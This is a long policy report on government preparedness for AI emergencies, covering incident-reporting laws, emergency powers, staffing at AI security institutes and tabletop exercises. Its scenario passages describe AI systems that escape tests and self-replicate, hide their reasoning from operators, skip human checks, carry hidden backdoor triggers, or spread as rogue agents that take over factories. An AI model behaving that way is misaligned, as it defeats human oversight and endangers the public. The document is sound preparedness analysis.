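Britain's National Risk Register lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. Most of the register deals with acute risks, such as floods, explosions and cyberattacks, which happen at a particular time and call for an emergency response. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each acute risk and score its likelihood and impact. They analyse chronic risks separately.

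This approach is sensible for AI's gradual effects on employment or public debate, but it suits sudden failures badly. The scored scenarios include cyberattacks and power cuts, some of which AI might cause, but none in which operators lose control of an AI system.

Moving AI to the acute list would not solve the problem by itself. The 2023 edition gave the likelihood of deliberate attacks over two years and of other events over five. It put everything below 0.2 per cent in a single bottom band, so a one-in-a-thousand hazard was rated the same as a one-in-a-million hazard. Loss of control is especially hard to place on such a scale because experts cannot agree on how likely the outcomes are. The House of Lords Library quotes a finding by the government's AI Security Institute that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving. Planners can write and rehearse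 a scenario without first agreeing on its likelihood.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the British government lacks the legal powers it would need to intervene in a crisis, and called the voluntary commitments on which it relies "imperfect and fragile". Gevao summarises the analysis for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The Centre proposed an AI bill that would give ministers emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what the companies do, and restrict access to AI models. The bill would also require companies to report serious incidents. The Centre also wanted a published national AI security strategy, modelled on Britain's strategy for biological threats, and regular tests of the country's readiness involving AI companies. TIME gave disrupted infrastructure and a terrorist attack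 as examples of the disasters the Centre had in mind.

Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers could probably use it if an AI system were shutting down power stations. Specific powers for AI emergencies would still be useful, because without them lawyers would have to draft the regulations during the crisis and decide whether the Act's conditions applied. That decision would be harder if a model had escaped but not yet damaged anything. Ministers have never used the Act's emergency powers, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament instead.

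Many of the companies are also American. A British minister could restrict access to a model within Britain but would have trouble enforcing an order to switch off computers in Virginia.

Cybersecurity law covers part of the gap. The National Cyber Security Centre grades attacks by severity, up to "national cyber emergency", which gives officials an agreed way to escalate them. In its 2025 review, it counted 429 incidents, 204 of them "nationally significant", according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before the House of Commons in May 2026, would extend this system and let ministers direct regulated organisations, such as data centres, when national security is at risk. An AI fault with no attacker behind it, such as a medical model that starts recommending the wrong doses, would fit poorly into a system that officials designed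 to deal with hackers.

Researchers have pointed to other gaps in British arrangements. The Centre had earlier warned that the technology ministry might not hear about many AI incidents, including failures in public services (UKAuthority, *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*). In February 2026 a centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, urged ministers to write a crisis response strategy for AI-generated disinformation after terrorist attacks and similar events. It was concerned that people use AI tools after such events to incite violence (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

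### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act has two reporting rules. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Article 73 applies to systems classed as high-risk because of how they are used, such as software that helps run a water supply or screen job applicants. The American state laws concentrate on the largest AI developers.

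| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | The market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
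| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any suitable public safety authority | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets the reporting deadlines that the article lacks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the Code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company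 to delay.

These duties start on different dates. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's follows a year later. In the EU, the Article 55 duties have applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, in many cases until December 2027. The proposal did not change the Article 55 duties. The American laws are under threat from an executive order against state AI regulation, which Trump signed in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues think the state laws will generally survive unless Congress passes a law to override them.

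A law's definitions matter as much as its deadlines. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but not if they do so in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and began in a test of hacking skills, so a lawyer could argue that SB 53 did not cover it. A state that wants early warning needs reports of near misses like this one.

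Most of the deadlines are more useful for learning from an incident than for stopping it. Fifteen days is long enough to find out what went wrong. But if a faulty update is spreading through driverless cars, even 24 hours is too long, and officials will probably hear about it first from the police or television. The deadlines also don't help until someone at the company notices the problem.

The authority that receives a report may also be unable to act on it. SB 53 gives California's emergency office information but no power to take a model offline. The European Commission has more power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that does not comply. But the drafters wrote that power for market supervision, and a government would still need a faster procedure for the first hours of an emergency.

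### China's four phases

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. On paper, this goes further than the United States had in 2024, when Wasil and colleagues noted that the National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

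Zhang and colleagues take the listing as a sign that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. One entry is weak evidence for that, since "AI security" could also refer to leaked data or forbidden content. Other documents support their reading better. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. A safety framework from a national standards committee lists loss of human control and weapons of mass destruction among the risks.

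Chinese emergency law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 the standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, so a company whose model has been tampered with can look up how serious the incident is.

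China's binding rules are narrower. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch if the AI could influence public opinion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for AI emergencies remain underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and to make each developer commit in advance to what it will do if a model crosses a set threshold. Comparing the problem to fire safety, they say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes, and their proposals would do more to prevent emergencies than to respond to them.

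China's government faces fewer legal obstacles than most to ordering a company to shut down a model. This may let it respond faster, but it also illustrates the main objection to emergency powers over AI, which is that a government can use powers meant to protect the public to police political speech as well. To pass the 2023 assessment, for example, a company must show that its model is reliable and also that it upholds "core socialist values".

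### Powers that a government could abuse

A government with the power to restrict AI models in an emergency could also use it to censor them. It might declare a crisis shortly before an election and block a chatbot that gives voters unwelcome answers, or punish a company whose owner supports the opposition. Governments have often cited public safety when cutting off the internet during protests and elections. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that researchers for a global index found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of 135 countries. Those cases involve governments' own use of AI, so they do not measure how often ministers would abuse a power to give orders to AI companies. They are still a good reason not to give ministers wide powers without safeguards.

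Britain's Civil Contingencies Act shows how a legislature can limit emergency powers in advance. Ministers may make emergency regulations under it only if the need is urgent, existing law may not be enough, and the measures are proportionate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. They cannot ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. A law on AI emergencies could adopt the same limits and add a right for companies to appeal quickly to a court. It could also require ministers to use the Centre's three powers in order of severity, first demanding information, then giving instructions, and only then restricting access.

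These limits delay action, and the longest delay comes from requiring a judge to approve an order before it takes effect. If a fault is spreading by the minute, it would be better to let a named official act at once and have the order lapse within a few days unless a court or parliament confirms it. Review also matters because honest mistakes can do damage. For example, an official who takes a model offline to stop a suspected cyberattack may disable hospitals that depend on it.

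Withholding the powers does not remove the danger, because without a clear law, ministers in a crisis would probably improvise. They might put private pressure on companies or stretch a statute that Parliament passed for another purpose, and nobody would have set limits on what they did. Clear powers also make detailed planning possible. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that Britain could not have designed or carried out its 1939 War Book, the government's plan for entering a war, without emergency powers already in place.

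### Scoring 24 countries

Case studies of a few large powers may misrepresent the rest of the world. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information collected up to 31 August 2026. The indicators include laws, institutions, technical testing, compliance checks and incident reporting.

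Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation. They did worse on testing AI systems, verifying that companies keep their commitments, and holding people accountable. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Gaps were also particularly clear in emergency response, reviews after incidents, and cross-border information sharing and exercises. As in the American and British cases, governments have found it easier to set up a body responsible for AI than to decide what it would do in an emergency.

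The assessment deserves some caution. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, although one of the three leaders was a Cambridge researcher. Employees of AI developers such as Alibaba and Baidu also contributed. The conference warns against treating the results as a ranking. The researchers excluded military uses of AI and stopped collecting information before the American task force existed.

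A country's score also depends on what the scorers choose to count. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, found average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent between major rankings of AI readiness and governance, where 100 per cent would mean perfect agreement. Counting documents can also make governments look better prepared than they are if the documents are non-binding. The index that recorded government misuse found that 78 per cent of the responsible AI frameworks it counted in the global South were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the global North.

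### Secret plans and untested ones

Governments do not publish everything. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) reports that countries with publicly available information about their AI governance score markedly higher in one international index. The Forum says this is because openness helps governments improve, but a government that prepares in secret will also score badly, however good its preparations. An intelligence chief leads the American task force, which could have classified plans.

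The lack of a public law is stronger evidence of a gap in preparedness than the lack of a public plan, because governments can keep plans secret, but a company that receives an unwelcome order will ask which law requires it to obey. The findings that Britain lacks specific powers over AI companies and that the American order of June 2026 relies on cooperation are therefore better supported than any claim that either government has no plan.

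Secrecy can also make a plan worse. Hospitals, electricity companies and robot operators would have to carry out much of the response to an AI emergency, and they can't rehearse instructions they have never seen. Mason describes a similar problem in the preparations for 1939, when planners assumed that civil servants who had not seen the War Book could activate it.

Even a published plan may fail if the emergency differs from the one it was written for. Britain, for example, had a plan for pandemic influenza when COVID-19 arrived. Readers can at least check whether a plan covers decisions that are likely to cause delay, such as when an incident becomes a national emergency. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which participants without agreed escalation thresholds spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

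## Staff, money and technical knowledge inside government

To carry out an emergency plan for AI, a government needs some staff who understand how the failing system works. Governments tend to keep these specialists in one small office. The best-known of these offices are the AI security institutes, which test advanced AI models and advise governments on their risks.

### Four small offices

Britain's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute called itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so a warning can reach the top of government quickly. The institute is part of the technology ministry and tests unreleased models by agreement with their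 developers.

The American counterpart has had three names in three years and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Like the British institute, it relies on developers' cooperation. It had slightly over 20 staff in 2025, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

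The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Many are lawyers and policy specialists, so the office may have fewer people testing models than the British institute. But the AI Office has much stronger legal backing through the Commission's powers under the AI Act.

In 2024, Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. Two government bodies had put S$50 million into the centre in 2022. The institute does research and testing and has no power to regulate companies.

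### Turmoil at the American centre

The Commerce Department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

The centre has also stopped publishing its test results. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd asked two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered it to stop (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Officials elsewhere in government may still see the findings, but a hospital or electricity company deciding whether to rely on a model cannot, even though it would have to cope if the model failed.

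In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could now be softened to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it influence and money. The move could have both effects. In an emergency, direct access to the president would save time, but only if the officials felt free to deliver bad news.

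The administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The centre would gain testers, but the same request would reduce funding for the scientists around it by cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

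Obernolte also sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A House committee advanced the bill in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A law would not by itself give the centre power over developers, but it would make the centre harder for an administration to close or repurpose.

### Comparisons with the companies

O'Brien and colleagues note that the most highly paid AI researchers can earn eight-figure sums in a year. One such researcher therefore costs a company at least as much as the American centre's annual budget. Federal employees' pay is capped at six figures. In 2025, for example, an agency could pay outside experts hired as consultants at a rate of no more than about $163,000 a year.

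The comparison explains why governments struggle to recruit, but it exaggerates how far behind they are. Only a few researchers earn that much, and companies pay part of it in shares. Developers also spend most of their money building models and serving customers, which a government tester does not have to do. America's road-safety regulator crash-tests cars for far less than carmakers spend designing them.

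In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable of cyberattacks than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester who can afford to run a model for only an hour may miss an attack that the model would find after a day. So a government could hire excellent staff and still underestimate a danger because it had not bought them enough computing power.

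Headcounts are also a poor guide to what an office could do in an emergency. They leave out contractors and secret staff, and do not show whether anyone is on duty at night or has the authority to call a company's chief executive. The American centre could have kept all its staff through 2026 and still become less useful to the public when it stopped publishing.

### The agencies that would run the response

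If an AI-assisted attack shut down American power stations, much of the response would fall to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rather than to testing institutes. Both agencies, which are part of the Department of Homeland Security, have shrunk. CISA began 2025 with about 3,300 employees and lost roughly a third of them within a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that FEMA's workforce fell by about a tenth, to roughly 23,000, in the first five months of 2025.

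The auditors also found that on 1 June 2025, the first day of the hurricane season, only 12 per cent of FEMA's incident management staff were available to deploy. The rest were working on earlier disasters or unavailable for other reasons. An AI emergency in a bad hurricane year would require the same staff as the hurricanes.

These cuts weaken the government's general ability to respond to disasters, but its capacity to handle AI emergencies doesn't necessarily fall in proportion. Some of CISA's losses were in work such as election security, which would matter little in a power outage. Losing even a few people, however, can do great damage if they are the only ones who understand both power grids and AI.

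The department has also lost AI expertise. It hired about 50 specialists for an AI Corps in 2024, but some have since left. In March 2025 it disbanded an advisory board on AI safety that included leaders from AI companies and critical infrastructure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the department the natural leader of preparations for AI emergencies because it already coordinates disaster response across industries. But CSET says the department and its partner agencies would need more AI expertise to do the job.

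### Seven crises that need outside experts

No government could afford to keep every specialist it might need on its payroll. The alternative is surge capacity, the ability to bring outside experts into government within days. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI and Cambridge ERA, concludes that the American government could not do this.

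O'Brien and colleagues described seven crises that they thought plausible within two to five years. In one, a company releases a model that can work out gaps in American spy-satellite coverage from public information. In another, a military warning system raises false alarms, skips the required human checks and hides its reasoning when operators question it.

Two are cyber crises. A hostile state activates a hidden flaw in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure, or an espionage agent built by American intelligence escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet. The remaining three involve biological or chemical weapons:

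- Hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design and post them online.
- Someone gets around a commercial model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- An AI agent at a drug company designs a poison and tries to recruit people online to put it in a reservoir.

The infrastructure crisis shows most clearly why ordinary cyber specialists might not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that several grid operators share an AI system to defend their networks. Power flows begin to fluctuate for no clear reason, but the system reports no problems and has stopped flagging a type of intrusion it used to catch. The operators find no malware. The system may be helping the attackers if it keeps running, but turning it off means returning to separate older systems during what may be an attack. Someone has to examine the model itself for a hidden trigger,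 then check whether other infrastructure uses models with the same flaw.

O'Brien and colleagues use the scenarios to work out which skills a government would need, and do not estimate how likely each one is. The Hugging Face break-in has since made the escaped espionage agent easier to believe. The companies had the experts in that break-in, but in the espionage agent and military warning system scenarios, the government itself runs the system that fails, so it could not leave the repair to a company.

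### Months to hire, months to clear

American agencies can skip the normal competition for jobs in several ways. O'Brien and colleagues judged three of them most useful in a crisis.

| Route | Who can join | Main restriction | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Excludes companies and independent researchers | Three to six months, sometimes a year |
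| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company employees | Cannot do the work of the agency's regular staff | Can be fast, but internal reviews may slow it |
| Schedule A appointment | Usually anyone, depending on the category | The government pays the full salary, and some categories limit days worked per year | Weeks or months |

Even these fast routes typically take three to six months. The people with the most relevant experience work at AI companies, which the loan scheme excludes. Many also own shares in their employers. Conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell those shares before advising the government on AI, and few would sell for a three-week job.

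Security clearance adds further delay. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. Access to the most sensitive intelligence generally takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only citizens can get a clearance, and most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI skills were born abroad, though some have since become citizens. Agencies apply different standards on past drug use, so some reject candidates whom others would accept. Temporary clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

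These times are mostly for normal hiring, and a government in a crisis would skip some steps. An official can also call an engineer for advice without hiring anyone. The delays matter most when the expert needs to see classified material or work inside government systems, as with the military warning system.

### A reserve of AI experts

O'Brien and colleagues mainly propose a national AI reserve corps, modelled partly on military reserves. The government would recruit specialists from companies, universities and non-profits, clear them in advance and leave them in their normal jobs until it needed them. They would train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. Each could serve up to 130 days a year under lighter conflict-of-interest rules, and employers could top up their government pay where the law allowed.

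Some part of government has to run the reserve, and every candidate has drawbacks. NIST understands AI but has little experience of crises. The White House has prestige but few staff to run the reserve, and a new president might drop it. The Department of Energy has scientists, but emergency response is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security has the right legal duties, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it because of its bureaucracy and their objections to some of what it does.

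A reserve would remove the delays over hiring and clearance, but the government would still have to compete with companies for people. If a company's model were failing across the country, the company would want its best engineers working on the problem, and rivals that feared the same fault would want to keep their own engineers too. Reservists from the company might also have to advise the government on whether to shut down their employer's product. A reserve would therefore need many members from universities and non-profits, even if they knew less about the latest models.

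Agencies could take some cheaper steps within months. They could list the AI specialists they already employ, since officials often don't know who works in other agencies. They could also write emergency clauses into contracts with technology firms, so that contractors who already have security clearances could switch to crisis work. An agency can usually order new work under a suitable existing contract within weeks. But by law, only government employees can make some decisions, and an agency needs its own experts to judge whether a contractor's advice is sound.

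The federal personnel office could create a new category of fast appointments for AI emergencies under Schedule A without waiting for Congress to act. The head of that office, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, could start the process.

The diagnosis rests partly on interviews with current and former officials and outside experts, because nobody has a full count of the government's AI specialists. It is well supported on hiring rules, which anyone can check, but less so on how many experts the government lacks.

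### Whether using AI would help

Governments can also increase capacity by giving existing staff better tools. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the American government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies and that this will weaken its response to emergencies. AI could make crises faster and more complicated, and officials working at their usual speed might not keep up. For example, if a faulty model caused thousands of errors in hospitals overnight, an agency with a well-tested AI system could sort the reports by morning, a job that might otherwise take a week.

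Vaintrob's stronger argument is that adopting AI slowly now could lead agencies to adopt it recklessly later. Agencies need months or years to buy software, organise their data and train staff. If they put this off until a crisis, they will be under pressure to install powerful systems with little testing, perhaps from the few companies then able to supply them.

The evidence for a gap is better than the evidence that it harms emergency response. Vaintrob cites figures showing that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. But the Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that the number of AI uses at 11 federal agencies had grown from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. In these counts, a tool that summarises meetings has the same weight as one that looks for intruders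 in a power network. The counts also cannot show whether an agency could keep working if its AI failed.

Vaintrob acknowledges that adoption has its own dangers. Officials who depend on a company's systems may find it harder to regulate that company, and a poorly tested system could cause an emergency. The most useful tools for preparedness are probably those that emergency staff already use in their routine work and can do without if necessary.

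### Expertise elsewhere

Small institutes look less worrying when other parts of the government also have relevant expertise. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers and classified knowledge of weapons. One person interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity* said that staff shortages were less severe there and that the laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realise. The National Security Agency also has an AI security centre, but secrecy makes its size hard to judge.

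These bodies already work with developers. According to CSET, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and the American centre has worked with the laboratories on chemical and biological tests that use classified data. A company could not do such tests alone, because it lacks the secret information needed to recognise a dangerous answer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed in partnership with the centre, in October 2026.

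Testing AI models before release gives officials a head start in an emergency. If criminals begin attacking hospitals with the help of a model that officials have tested, the officials may already know its strengths and have contacts at the company that developed it. But testing does not prepare them to restore the hospitals' computers.

Companies also share information voluntarily. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to manage severe risks and be open with outsiders, including governments. Several have published frameworks describing how they will respond if a model becomes dangerous. Microsoft and OpenAI have monitored attackers together, and CISA and its industry partners have held exercises on AI and cybersecurity.

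This cooperation adds to government capacity but is not included in a count of government employees. It is least dependable when a company has something to lose, and CSET suggests legislation if developers do not disclose enough. Officials also need to know enough to notice when a company's account is incomplete or mistaken, particularly since those who took part in simulated crises relied heavily on developers for technical answers.

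## What crisis exercises with officials found

Since 2020, researchers and governments have run around a hundred tabletop exercises about AI, in which participants talk through what they would do in an invented crisis. The exercises give some idea of how officials would use their existing laws, staff and plans.

### How a "Day After" exercise runs

Most of the published results come from RAND, an American research organisation that uses a format called "The Day After". According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, its researchers applied the format to nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks.

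The AI version takes two hours, and players don't need to prepare. In the American exercises, ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security crises. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

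In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis using invented intelligence reports and public information. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players decide again. The facilitator then asks them to reassess what they did in the first turn. This structure can expose early decisions that make later ones harder.

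Notetakers record each discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario, looking for the judgements the players' advice depended on and the capabilities and plans the players wanted. Girven said the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios by October 2025, when RAND published its first results. Girven described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

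### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise held over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, an attack through driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

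The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

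Some players looked for steps worth taking no matter who was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

In every run, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and the government would need to know which ones were in use around the country. Companies would have to carry out much of the shutdown, and some manufacturers were abroad. A hijacked machine might also ignore a remote command, so some players suggested building in physical switches. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

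Players also doubted that they could shut down everything, which would have avoided the need to choose. They could not estimate how much their emergency measures would harm the public, and they had no list of the infrastructure most in need of protection. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but it was too general to use for deciding what to unplug first.

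Players disagreed more in the second turn. They wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they were relying on to coordinate their other actions.

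Of the 50 people in the participant table, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had eleven officials and no analysts, while another had one official and eleven analysts. The doubts about shutdown also came up in the officials-only run, so they were not just outsiders' guesses about government.

### FlowGPT and the national champion

In 2026, RAND published the results of three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European arm developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

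In the story, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. If it acted against the company, it would have to admit that it had failed to manage the risk, and it would damage a business that ministers had presented as a national asset.

This conflict was one of the main topics in all three countries. To protect vulnerable systems, officials proposed measures ranging from simulated attacks on critical systems to restrictions on access to FlowGPT. Simulated attacks would not have hurt the developer as restrictions would, but they would have done little to slow the criminals that week. Real ministers would probably find it harder than the players did to act against such a company, because they would have more at stake.

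The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous FlowGPT was, because they had no independent way to assess it. But the state's support for the company could also help the government here, as RAND suggests using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. For example, a ministry could make a grant conditional on access to the company's safety tests, but it would have to set that condition before a crisis.

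In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It is as capable as FlowGPT but has few safeguards. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no similar way to control the new model. If ministers restricted FlowGPT in the first turn, their national champion is now losing customers while the criminals switch to its rival.

The officials' priorities included agreeing on thresholds for escalation. They also wanted reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. Without such reviews, their agencies could not decide which systems to protect first. They preferred giving specific advice to the people most at risk over issuing general warnings to the public or saying nothing.

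Negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help during the crisis, so the officials wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

### A virus and a race

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants, who included senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI had changed the nature of biological threats or only made existing ones worse. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the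 people who might misuse them.

Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government would also want these for natural outbreaks, so it can fund them without first settling the argument about AI. A later section covers the longer history of exercises about ordinary pandemics.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. Over six runs of the exercise, players struggled to judge whether such technical claims were true (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, 2025).

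The players' advice also depended on their beliefs about AI. Those who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. A real cabinet might divide the same way, and more information about the company's model would resolve only part of the disagreement.

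### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer game about competition between countries and companies to build very powerful AI. Players usually form four teams, one each for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that they and another facilitator ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

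In most games, companies' technology advanced faster than governments could plan for it. Government teams tended to react to the latest problem, and sometimes lost interest in AI safety after taking strong action early on. Theft of AI secrets was common. Governments that tried to negotiate at the last minute usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides, and some teams that did reach agreements broke them.

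But the game is weak evidence about governments because few players were officials. University courses, student groups and other training courses accounted for 19 of the 43 games, and AI companies for four. The rules also make governments slow. Each team can take only two policy actions per two-year turn, and the designers made companies race ahead unless governments regulate or plan in advance. Players could have overcome these limits and mostly did not, but the game cannot show that real governments are equally slow.

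No team playing a company postponed the release of its most powerful AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risks and talked about safety during the game, but competition seems to have outweighed their concern, at least when the danger was imaginary and the aim was to win.

### Exercises that governments ran

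France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, prepared a crisis exercise for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The exercise was meant to strengthen cooperation. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), the facilitators' briefing, describes a scenario involving an airport, an AI supplier and a company called Novatrade Capital. An attacker gets into the systems before the exercise begins. Opportunistic criminals then attack, followed by a state-sponsored group. The attack includes tampering with an AI system's training data, so restoring ordinary computers might not be enough to repair the damage.

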